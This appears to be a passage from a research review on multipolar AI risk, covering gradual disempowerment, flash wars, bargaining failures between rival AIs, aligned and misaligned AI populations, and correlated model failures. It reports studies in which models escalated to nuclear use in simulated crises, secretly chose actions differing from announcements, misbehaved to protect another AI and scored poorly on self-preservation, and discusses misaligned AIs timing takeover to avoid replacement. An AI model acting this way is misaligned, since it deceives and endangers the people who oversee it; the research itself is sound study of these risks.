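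Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either depend on misaligned AIs or end with a few humans holding all the power. Wages may vanish, but the income from machines would go to their owners, who by default are human. If AIs somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent. Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence, but guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each about ten times more likely than universal disempowerment with aligned AIs.

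The people left in power would include the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how they would lose everything. They could ask truthful AIs what was coming, and they would find it easier to cooperate because they would be few and would deal with one another repeatedly. At worst, they could wait in a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AIs competed above ground, and later take control of whatever their AIs had won. Most other people might have no such protection. As with a sole owner, humanity's survival could depend on how many people the powerful chose to save.

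Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that the nominal head of an institution often doesn't control it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. AIs could likewise serve a government as an institution while its officials merely approved the AIs' decisions. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power by accident. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and his successors gave up powers partly because of what happened to him. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the problem and change the AIs' goals, or why AIs loyal to a state would neglect its formal duty to protect its people.

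After this exchange, Kulveit still has a good argument that people can gradually lose power they formally hold. But the argument doesn't show that an institution where this happened would let its own citizens die, which might require it to disregard its laws as well as its leaders.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when people can rely on their usefulness to an AI to protect them. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if it depends on them enough, or if they can impose large enough losses on it. Without either kind of leverage, people depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni points out that if AIs remain tools, the stronger party is the group of people who control them, and what matters is how much that group cares about everyone else.

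Competition can wear that care away, as Millidge also warns, because AIs that leave resources for people grow more slowly. In Mohseni's model, less generous AIs spread unless their expected penalty exceeds the share that generous AIs give away. For example, if generous AIs leave people 2 percent of resources and monitors catch half of the offenders, the penalty must exceed 4 percent of an offender's resources. The same logic would apply to owners who leave more or less to the rest of humanity. A penalty that small sounds easy to impose, which fits Christiano's view that the competitive pressure is weak, but it must be enforced for as long as the competition lasts.

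People also can't all depend on one generous owner. Mohseni finds that when several AIs care about people somewhat, each benefits from what the others provide for people and so has less reason to contribute. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to what they need to be as well off as before AI, or lower. Being as well off as before AI is far from extinction, so this result is much more worrying for people's share of the future than for their survival.

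Public resistance could interrupt this process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, through feedback loops that only make things worse. Historically, people have reacted to new technologies according to what they believed was coming, and the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke mass movements and major conflict. A revolt has the best chance while people still run the power stations, but in Critch's story people get plenty of cheap goods during those years and have little reason to revolt. In the version with automated banks, stopping the firms later would mean a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

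Davidson also tries to build the strongest case for a gradual process that kills everyone. The process requires decades of cultural change, in which successionism becomes popular, countries come to believe that their own AIs are superior and worth racing for, and people treat warnings as personal attacks. Davidson finds this scenario more coherent than expected but still unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die off, and that might stop happening. People who expect very long and pleasant lives should also take fewer risks with them.

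The same scenario contains a more practical obstacle to cooperation. To confirm that a rival's AI would keep a treaty, a country would need its own AI to inspect the rival AI's code and training data. The rival might refuse, because it hasn't inspected the first country's AI either and can't trust it not to steal secrets.

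## Many AIs serving rival humans: extinction through war

Rival owners who all want to live could ruin the air by accident or go to war. In a war, an AI's loyalty to its owners both protects people and endangers them. Each AI tries to keep its own people alive, which an AI that serves nobody has no reason to do. But each AI also has a reason to kill the enemy's people, because they direct the enemy's AI. Enemy civilians also become useful hostages, because an AI that serves a government has to take threats to that government's cities seriously, while an AI that doesn't care about people can ignore them.

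Nuclear powers already hold each other's populations hostage, because they no longer have to defeat an enemy's army before they can destroy its population. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He expects advanced AI to add new ways of harming people from a distance, but to leave both sides as vulnerable as they are today.

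### Flash wars

Critch tells a story called "Flash War" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries each build an AI that monitors foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. In one version, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically against any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the other version, human teams watch the detection systems, under public orders to retaliate in the same way. The faulty system misinforms one team, and the resulting war also kills everyone.

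The outcome is the same because in both versions each country deters a massive threat with a massive threat of its own. Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would help, but small risks add up. If each system had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a false alarm that nobody caught in time, two systems would have about a 10 percent chance of starting a war within fifty years, and ten systems would have a 39 percent chance.

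Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The second version of Critch's story suggests that this may not be enough, because the people making those decisions depend on their instruments for information. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automated launch decisions and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

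Critch's detectors malfunction, but a commenter on the essay proposed a scenario in which every AI works as designed and means well by its owner. Leaders hand most military decisions to AIs that they wrongly believe are extremely competent at war. The AIs commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation, tell their leaders so, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that leaving it to the AIs is still their best chance. Because the AIs are bad at bargaining and unsure how determined the other side is, they fight until humanity is extinct or can never recover.

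Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should be reasonably good at forecasting where its own threats might lead. Bargaining could still break down, but the AI should have warned its owner of the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might see an AI outperform people in many other fields and wrongly assume that it would also outperform them in war. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might fear that doing so during a war would leave them at a decisive disadvantage.

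The scenario therefore needs AIs that are good enough to earn their owners' trust but bad at one kind of forecast. Rendall and colleagues suggest this is plausible because AI abilities improve unevenly, and a system short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. The scenario becomes less plausible as AIs become more capable, so the danger of a flash war may be greatest fairly early. Critch adds that a slower war gives people more opportunities to make peace.

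### Why well-informed rivals might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so they could usually do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 40 to the first state (60 − 20) and 20 to the second (40 − 20). Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the first state between 40 and 80, so a war between them would be a bargaining failure.

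In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon traced such failures mainly to each side's private information about its own strength and to promises that neither side can be made to keep. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both problems to arise between rival AIs.

Private information matters because it lets both sides be overconfident. If the first state in the example believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 60. If the second believes its chance is 70 percent, it will demand at least 50, and there isn't enough to meet both demands. AI could help by giving leaders better information, monitoring agreements and making fewer errors of judgement. But Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of them are often very inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing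 that a cyberattack had already crippled its defences.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slower progress would help. Kreps thinks a long, uncertain period before AI reaches human level is the most dangerous, because states will misjudge one another's capabilities. In her view, a faster race might be safer if it were also more transparent. Brundage replies that speed leads companies and states to cut corners on safety. States racing for a military advantage also have strong reasons to keep secrets, so a fast but transparent race may be hard to achieve.

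The prospect of extinction should make a deal easier to reach if the AIs are honest with their owners. Suppose each state in the example values its people's survival at 1,000, and both AIs estimate a 5 percent chance that a war would kill everyone. This raises each side's expected loss from war by 50. Even the overconfident states would now accept peace, the first in return for 10 and the second for 0. Two AIs indifferent to human deaths would ignore this extra loss and still prefer to fight.

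The problem of making binding promises is harder to solve. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI might let states commit themselves in ways that are impossible today. But a loyal AI obeys its owner, so its promise lasts only until the owner orders it to do something else. For the promise to bind, the owner would have to give up the power to issue that order, and the other side would have to be able to verify that it had. An AI that serves nobody has an advantage here because it could in principle alter itself to keep a promise without asking anyone.

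Rapid progress makes promises even less credible, because it can quickly change who would win a war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI that is behind has no reason to make concessions to the leading AI, since the leader could accept them and still gain by attacking. Concessions may even make the leader more inclined to attack later. A state that expects its rival to gain a monopoly faces a similar problem and may attack before that happens.

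Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, but found them a less convincing cause of war, because states can usually offer compensation in another form. AI could make compensation easier by making people much richer. It could also create a new prize that looks indivisible, if leaders believe that the first state to build superintelligence will rule the world. Even then, states could share control of a joint project, which would be easier than sharing the government of a disputed territory such as Taiwan.

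### Attack, lag and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their main model that AIs don't bargain at all. The leader and its rival each need the same time *T* before they can start preparing an attack or a defence, but the rival starts later by a lag *L*. If an attack takes time *A* to prepare, the leader can strike at *T* + *A*. If a defence takes time *D*, the rival is safe from *L* + *T* + *D* onwards. *T* appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader can eliminate its rival if

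*A* < *L* + *D*.

The lag favours the attacker. The leader wins if it can attack in less time than the lag, however quickly its rival can build a defence. It also wins if it can attack faster than its rival can build a defence, even with almost no lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each time as normally distributed. The table shows the calculations for their two examples.

| | Long lag, quick attack | Short lag, slow attack |
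|---|---|---|
| Lag | 60 ± 3 | 15 ± 3 |
| Attack time | 6 ± 1 | 30 ± 3 |
| Defence time | 3 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Average margin (*L* + *D* − *A*) | 57 | −12 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Chance that the leader can win | almost 100% | about 0.3% |

The standard deviation of the margin is the square root of the sum of the three squared deviations. In the first example this is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3, so the average margin is 17 standard deviations above zero. In the second, it is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4, so the average margin is 2.75 standard deviations below zero.

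In late 2026, the leading American developers have public models of broadly similar ability, and the best openly available Chinese models trail them by some months. The gaps between developers' unreleased systems may be different. If a lag of months persisted until AIs could launch decisive attacks within days, the leader would have a large advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider roughly this case, with attack and defence both taking days. They find that, with one plausible set of probabilities, the leader can win at least 92 percent of the time. If preparing an attack took a year, the same lag would matter much less.

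They give some reason to expect attacks to be quick, at least in cyberwarfare. Suppose a system has a hundred hidden flaws, and attacker and defender each have the resources to find one at random. The defender has only a 1 percent chance of fixing the flaw the attacker uses. The defender gains the advantage only after investing enough to find nearly all the flaws.

An AI that could win a war still has to weigh what happens if its attack fails. Suppose it values eliminating its rival at 100, leaving the rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It would attack if its chance of success were above 20 percent. Now suppose a failed attack brings nuclear retaliation against the people it serves, which it values at −1,000. It would then attack only if its chance of success were above 96 percent. An AI with no people to protect might regard retaliation as a minor setback if most of its machines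 would survive. Loyalty to people therefore makes a first strike much less attractive, as long as the rival can retaliate.

Additional rivals also discourage attacks, because the leader has to eliminate all of them. If it had an independent 92 percent chance of beating each rival, it would have a 66 percent chance of beating five and a 43 percent chance of beating ten. The true chances would probably be lower, because the leader would have to divide its resources among several attacks. Each AI also faces more potential attackers, which is another reason to spend its time on defence.

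Doubt about who is ahead has a similar effect. An AI that is behind can win by attacking only if *L* + *A* < *D*, which is false in the first example in the table, where *L* + *A* is 66 and *D* is 3. If an AI in that example thought it was equally likely to be ahead or behind, it would put its chance of success at about 50 percent instead of almost 100 percent. It would also have to consider that the other AI might be about to strike, and that building a defence would save it only if the defence was finished in time.

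Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that this is consistent with Fearon's view that uncertainty about strength is a cause of war. Information helps to prevent wars when rivals can make a bargain and keep it. The AIs they describe can't, so information about who is ahead only shows the leader that it can attack safely. Whether states should reveal how advanced their AIs are therefore depends on whether they can also make credible promises.

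### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a successful attack disables the rival permanently. That may be realistic for software, but a state that has lost its best AI still has missile submarines. Fearon argues (in Kreps and colleagues) that AI is unlikely to change this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. With 200 targets and an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the attacker would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all.

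The defender could also lower those odds. It could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or choose its plans by tossing physical coins, whose results even a superintelligence couldn't predict without information it can't get. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in advance. Fearon accepts that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat these precautions, but says there might then be more serious problems than nuclear strategy.

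Rendall and colleagues are less sure that humans can set limits on what a superintelligence could do. They compare the attempt to gorillas trying to work out how people might defeat them. Fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could also make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon recognises that some of his own remedies are dangerous too. Hidden bombs in foreign cities, or missiles that accept no further orders after launch, would preserve deterrence but make a mistake much harder to undo.

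If Fearon is right, nuclear powers with loyal AIs will still be able to devastate one another. A crisis between them then resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute may outbid a richer and stronger opponent. This protects weak states from conquest, but it also allows a state to win by risking everybody's lives.

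### What AI models do in simulated crises

Researchers have started to test how language models bid in such auctions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

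At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller battlefield weapons) or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

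Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme nuclear action, and an accident turned it into all-out war. These two cases resemble Critch's story in that each accident was catastrophic only after the players had already escalated most of the way to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its earlier restraint led opponents to predict more restraint, and they sometimes failed to predict its final attack. When Claude played itself, the two sides reached nuclear use by the fourth turn even though each rated the other as highly credible.

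*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight models on a simpler task. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which asked how far a state should escalate in a crisis. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 multiple-choice prompts by changing which country faced the decision and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

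Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

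The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted nuclear use over a whole game rather than in a single decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of games. The observed rates were far higher, which suggests that playing against an escalating opponent also mattered. Payne's models also played to win as leaders with assigned personalities, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

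Neither study shows what a superintelligent adviser would do in a real crisis. Payne ran only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, whose other features may explain some of the change. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, used only English, and left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. No lives were at stake in either study. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that an AI that is polite and helpful elsewhere will be cautious in a crisis. They also somewhat weaken Shulman's reply to the flash-war scenario, because the models often described dangers well but failed to act on their own warnings.

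### Treaties and a shared enforcer

Loyal AIs would have good reasons to help their owners negotiate. Proposed agreements include a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI, an international agency to regulate it, and a single international project with a monopoly on research. The last resembles failed American plans from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring to verify such agreements. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which would require much more extensive monitoring.

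AI is especially hard to monitor because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. An inspector who wanted to know whether a data centre was designing weapons might have to see a state's most valuable commercial and military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Members would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware, and exclude from lucrative markets any company that refused. This would make later limits on military AI easier to write and check, but it would do little about civilian AI that could quickly switch to military work.

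A more ambitious solution is for the rivals to build an enforcer together. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast published in 2025, includes a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. If an AI like this controlled enough of both sides' weapons and computers, neither government could order a surprise attack. It could solve the commitment problem that an ordinary loyal AI can't, because no single owner could countermand it. It could also enforce limits on industry, like those in the treaty that would have saved the ten blocs in the commons game.

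A shared enforcer that could overrule both governments would make the world unipolar, with one dominant AI serving two or more principals. The rivals would be safer from each other but would depend on having designed the enforcer correctly. They would probably need their existing AIs to help build and inspect it, and a misaligned AI on either side might use the opportunity to put itself in charge. The handover would also be risky, because each side might worry that the other was keeping some weapons or an old AI in reserve.

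### Wars that leave survivors

Most wars that kill billions of people would not cause extinction. If a war killed 99.9 percent of a population of 8 billion, 8 million people would still be alive. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, with fewer than a billion dying in the initial explosions. Smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, but Greenblatt sees no strong argument that the resulting famine would kill far more people. AI might help the survivors grow food. Critch says little about how retaliation in his flash war would reach everyone, and the scenario probably requires weapons deadlier than present nuclear arsenals.

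Loyal AIs make survival more likely because an AI that wins a war still has people to protect, so a war with a clear winner should leave at least the winner's population alive. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill the people on both sides and in countries that took no part. Engineered diseases could spread that far, but Fearon notes that states have a reason to avoid them because they are hard to keep from infecting a state's own population. He worries more about individuals and small groups with access to such weapons, since only one of 8 billion people would have to release them.

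War could also kill everyone gradually. Critch imagines a world war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots to hunt the other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. Such a war might continue after the leaders died if their AIs kept following their last orders. A government could reduce this danger by making military orders expire unless a living person renewed them, but an enemy might then try to win by killing everyone authorized to renew them.

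Finally, war makes side-effect extinction more likely. An owner who pauses industry for a month loses some of their share of the future in a peaceful race, but might lose the war if there is one, so limits on pollution and waste heat would be among the first things the warring sides dropped. Shelters would also offer less protection than in peacetime. Each side would have a reason to destroy the shelters holding the enemy's leaders, and the people inside would need enough air and food to outlast both the fighting and the damage from the factories that supported it.

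## A mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs

In a mixed world, some powerful AIs would protect people and others would not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume such a world when they argue that many AIs are safer than one. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, there is a 90 percent chance that a single dominant AI will be misaligned. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be aligned, because the aligned share tends to get closer to 10 percent as the number of AIs grows. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that people are more likely to survive with many AIs.

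Their main doubt, in a draft they circulated for comments, is about persistent conflict. They accept that if rival AIs tend to get stuck in long, pointless wars, people might do better to take "a one-time risk of extinction" on a single AI. They don't estimate how likely such wars are, and advise readers who think one AI is safer to reverse each of their recommendations.

The thought experiment also leaves open how many of the AIs would need to be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned. With a tenth of the AIs aligned, their conclusion follows only if the critical mass is smaller than a tenth. That tenth might be enough to negotiate for people, but it would probably lose a war against the rest.

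### How many protectors people need

A protector here means an AI that will use its power to keep humanity alive. An AI that shares humanity's values is always a protector. An AI that only obeys its owner usually is, because most owners want people to survive. In a simple model, there are 20 equally powerful AIs, and each has an independent chance of being a protector.

| Protectors needed | Chance of having enough if each AI is aligned 10% of the time | Chance of having enough if each AI is aligned 90% of the time |
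|---|---|---|
| The only AI (for comparison) | 10% | 90% |
| At least 1 of 20 | 88% | Almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 20 | 32% | Almost 100% |
| At least 4 of 20 | 13% | Almost 100% |
| At least 5 of 20 | 4% | Almost 100% |
| A majority (11 of 20) | Less than one in a million | Almost 100% |
| At least 16 of 20 | Almost zero | 96% |
| At least 17 of 20 | Almost zero | 87% |
| All 20 | Almost zero | 12% |

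If alignment usually fails, 20 AIs are safer than one if four aligned AIs are enough to protect people, but more dangerous if it takes five. If each AI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, 20 AIs are safer as long as people can survive four misaligned ones. But if a single misaligned AI can ruin the Earth, all 20 must be aligned, and the chance of that is 12 percent, compared with 90 percent for one AI.

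Larger populations make the contrast sharper. If 1,000 AIs each have a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the number of aligned ones falls between 80 and 120 about 97 percent of the time. People are then almost certain to have enough protectors if they need 50, and almost certain not to if they need 150. A single AI gives them a 10 percent chance of being protected in either case.

Persistent conflict among the AIs matters most when alignment usually works. Suppose a long war could kill everyone even when there are enough protectors. If alignment works 10 percent of the time and one protector is enough, the chance of such a war would have to exceed 89 percent for a single AI to be safer. If people need four protectors, it would have to exceed only 25 percent. If alignment works 90 percent of the time and it is enough for most of the AIs to be protectors, a 10 percent chance of a fatal war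 cancels the whole advantage of having many AIs.

The comparison so far assumes that a misaligned ruler always kills everyone. Greenblatt puts the chance of that at about 25 percent, which would raise the chance of surviving one AI from 10 percent to 77.5 percent and also improve the odds of surviving many. If the 25 percent applied equally to any world with too few protectors, it would not change whether one AI or many is safer. But misaligned AIs in a race have more reason than a lone one to let industry grow unchecked, so they may be more likely to kill everyone. If it takes three protectors to guarantee human survival, 20 AIs are more dangerous than one when a population with fewer than three kills everyone more than 33 percent of the time.

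### Whether the AIs turn out alike

These figures assume that each AI's chance of being misaligned is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone who has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most organisations will find it cheaper to rent a copy than to train their own AI. A government that distrusts foreign systems might still build its own, but it would probably imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers also use existing AIs to help build new ones, and the new AIs may inherit the faults of the old. More reckless developers might try something different, but by the time they can afford to, the leading AIs may be far ahead of theirs.

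Shared data could have a similar effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that the way people write about AI shapes the alignment of models trained on that writing. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a large literature about rogue machines could push all of them toward misalignment.

There are also reasons to expect AIs to differ in alignment. Owners train a general model further for particular jobs, and this can change how it behaves elsewhere. *Alignment Pretraining* reports tests in which further training on narrow examples of harmful behaviour substantially raised models' overall rates of misalignment. Twenty copies of an aligned model could therefore become a mixture if a few owners trained theirs badly. Developers may also repair faults they find in early AIs, so that later ones are better aligned.

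To see how much this matters, suppose there is some probability that all 20 AIs turn out alike, either all aligned or all misaligned, and that otherwise each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Chance that all 20 turn out alike by default | At least 1 protector, at 10% alignment | At least 3 protectors, at 10% alignment | All 20 protectors, at 90% alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 32% | 12% |
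| 50% | 49% | 21% | 51% |
| 90% | 18% | 12% | 82% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

As the AIs become more alike, every figure moves towards the figure for a single AI. This hurts people if they need only a few aligned AIs to protect them, and helps them if any one misaligned AI could kill them. If the AIs' alignment is perfectly correlated, either all of them are aligned but have rival owners, or all of them are misaligned. People then face the dangers of competition with no better chance of having a protector than they would have with a single AI.

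Humans might also get less warning if all the AIs are misaligned than if only some are. In a mixed population, an aligned AI might expose a misaligned one, and a misaligned AI that expects developers to replace it with an aligned one has a reason to act early, before it is ready. If every likely replacement has similar goals, a misaligned AI can wait until they can all act together.

Current models often make the same ordinary mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and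 so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which resembles the search for a protector. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the models had judged independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. About 20 percent got none, roughly what six independent models would produce. Some of this agreement is harmless, since weak applicants should be rejected often. But if 20 AIs were equivalent to only six independent ones, each with a 10 percent chance of being a protector, the chance of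 at least one protector would be 47 percent instead of 88 percent.

Similar models are also poor judges of one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it marked wrong answers as correct if they matched its own. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the same company as the judge. An aligned AI that inspects other AIs might likewise miss the faults it shares with them, so even if there were enough aligned AIs to protect people, they might not recognise the threat.

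Developers can do something about this, though perhaps not much. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models produce text by compressing pairs of answers together, since answers that share patterns compress more. Pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The average correlation was about −0.2 after adjusting for the models' ability and how similar their answers were in meaning. Groups of five models picked for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. Picking models whose answers differed in meaning gave no such benefit once the researchers adjusted for shared patterns.

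Misaligned goals are different from errors on exams, and there is less evidence about them. All eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which came from six companies, three of them Chinese, misbehaved to protect another AI. So fierce competitors in two countries have produced models with the same unwanted tendency. Tieman and Markou note that the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face rarely refused. There were hundreds of these agents but hardly any protectors among them, which is a warning about relying on copies.

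*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) offers some evidence that AIs differ in how well aligned they are. It tested closed and openly available models on 37 kinds of behaviour and found one general factor, so a model that did well on one kind tended to do well on most others. Such a factor could not appear if every model were equally well aligned. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that models with better overall results tended to do worse on it. This exception matters because people may need to switch off a protector AI that turns out to be faulty.

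These studies make complete independence hard to believe, but they don't show that alignment is all or nothing. The models tested mostly do what people ask, and nobody has observed how alike the goals of superintelligent AIs would be if they could act without supervision.

### Whether aligned AIs keep their share of power

Real AIs will differ in power, so just counting the AIs that protect people can be misleading. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea is a poor and isolated state today, but if it could travel 200 years into the past with its current weapons, it might rule the world. Barak thinks humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as the AIs defending people have more resources than the AIs attacking them.

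On this view, one aligned AI with most of the world's computing power could protect humans better than 19 that share the rest. But starting with most of the computing power is not enough, because misaligned AIs might grow faster.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption gives a reason to expect shares of influence to stay roughly steady. The name comes from games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed way of winning, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both players can't win. Christiano argues similarly that if a misaligned AI has a good way of gaining influence over the long-term future, people with aligned AIs and similar resources should be able to use it too. Misaligned AIs that began with 1 percent of the world's resources would then end up with about 1 percent of the influence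 over the long-term future.

People and misaligned AIs want different kinds of things, unlike the players in those games. People may care more about the next few decades than about the distant future, and so invest less. Christiano thinks this would give misaligned AIs a one-time advantage, not one that keeps growing. He worries more about people who hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, or who could have an aligned AI but don't make the effort to get one.

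A different problem, raised by a critic, is that an obedient AI may defer to its owner even when the owner is mistaken, while a misaligned AI has no owner to defer to. The owner may not understand the best strategy, let alone approve it. Christiano answered that an aligned AI should do what its owner would want after careful thought, which for most owners would include gathering resources and leaving the owner in control of them. This helps if the AI can predict what the owner would want, but an owner who overrules the AI could still fall behind misaligned AIs.

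Copying a strategy also works only if making an AI safe doesn't make it less capable. Kosoy argues that safety methods must meet this condition if misaligned AIs are already in use, because aligned AIs will have to compete with them. She suspects that no method can fully meet it. In that case, aligned AIs would need a substantial head start.

If they don't get one, AIs that spend nothing on people will gradually outgrow them, as Millidge warns. Even without this pressure, AIs that keep learning from one another could drift away from human values, because most random changes to their values would make them less friendly to people. AIs might also exchange pieces of what they have learned, much as bacteria swap genes. That could spread a dangerous trait through a population that began as a mixture, or a useful correction just as quickly.

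How fast selection works depends on how much growth aligned AIs give up. Suppose that misaligned AIs double their industry every two months until industry uses all of the Sun's energy. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so this would take about 44 doublings, or a little over seven years. The table shows the share aligned AIs would have left by then if caring for people slowed their growth throughout.

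| Aligned AIs' share at the start | Share at the end if they grow 1% more slowly | Share at the end if they grow 10% more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.6% | 82% |
| 50% | 42% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.5% |

A 1 percent handicap hardly matters over this period, but a 10 percent handicap ruins aligned AIs unless they begin with an overwhelming majority. If they would otherwise start level with the misaligned AIs, they would need a head start of about ten months to make up for the 10 percent handicap.

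Shulman's argument about expansion through space suggests that the handicap could be tiny, because an AI can postpone most of what it wants to do for people. Safety is harder to postpone, because an AI that tests each successor before trusting it has to repeat the tests in every generation. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and other protective work at all times. This changes nobody's share if everybody contributes, but if only careful developers do, it becomes the kind of handicap that Kosoy warns about.

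The mixture could also improve over time. Millidge points out that human societies contain criminals and sociopaths and still remain mostly safe and cooperative. If defence is at least as easy as attack, enough aligned AIs could contain a rogue one and shut it down. Selection would then work against misaligned AIs, because any that people caught would lose everything. Even a fairly small risk of being caught could outweigh the gain from growing 1 percent faster.

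### Why the Earth is easier to ruin than to protect

Barak gives three reasons to think defenders would usually cope. Very large attacks may be disproportionately difficult, so an attacker with twice the resources might not be able to kill twice as many people. Better intelligence would often have helped the victims of past attacks more than the attackers, who misjudged what their attacks would achieve. If aligned AIs are ahead, they should also discover dangerous technologies first and have time to prepare.

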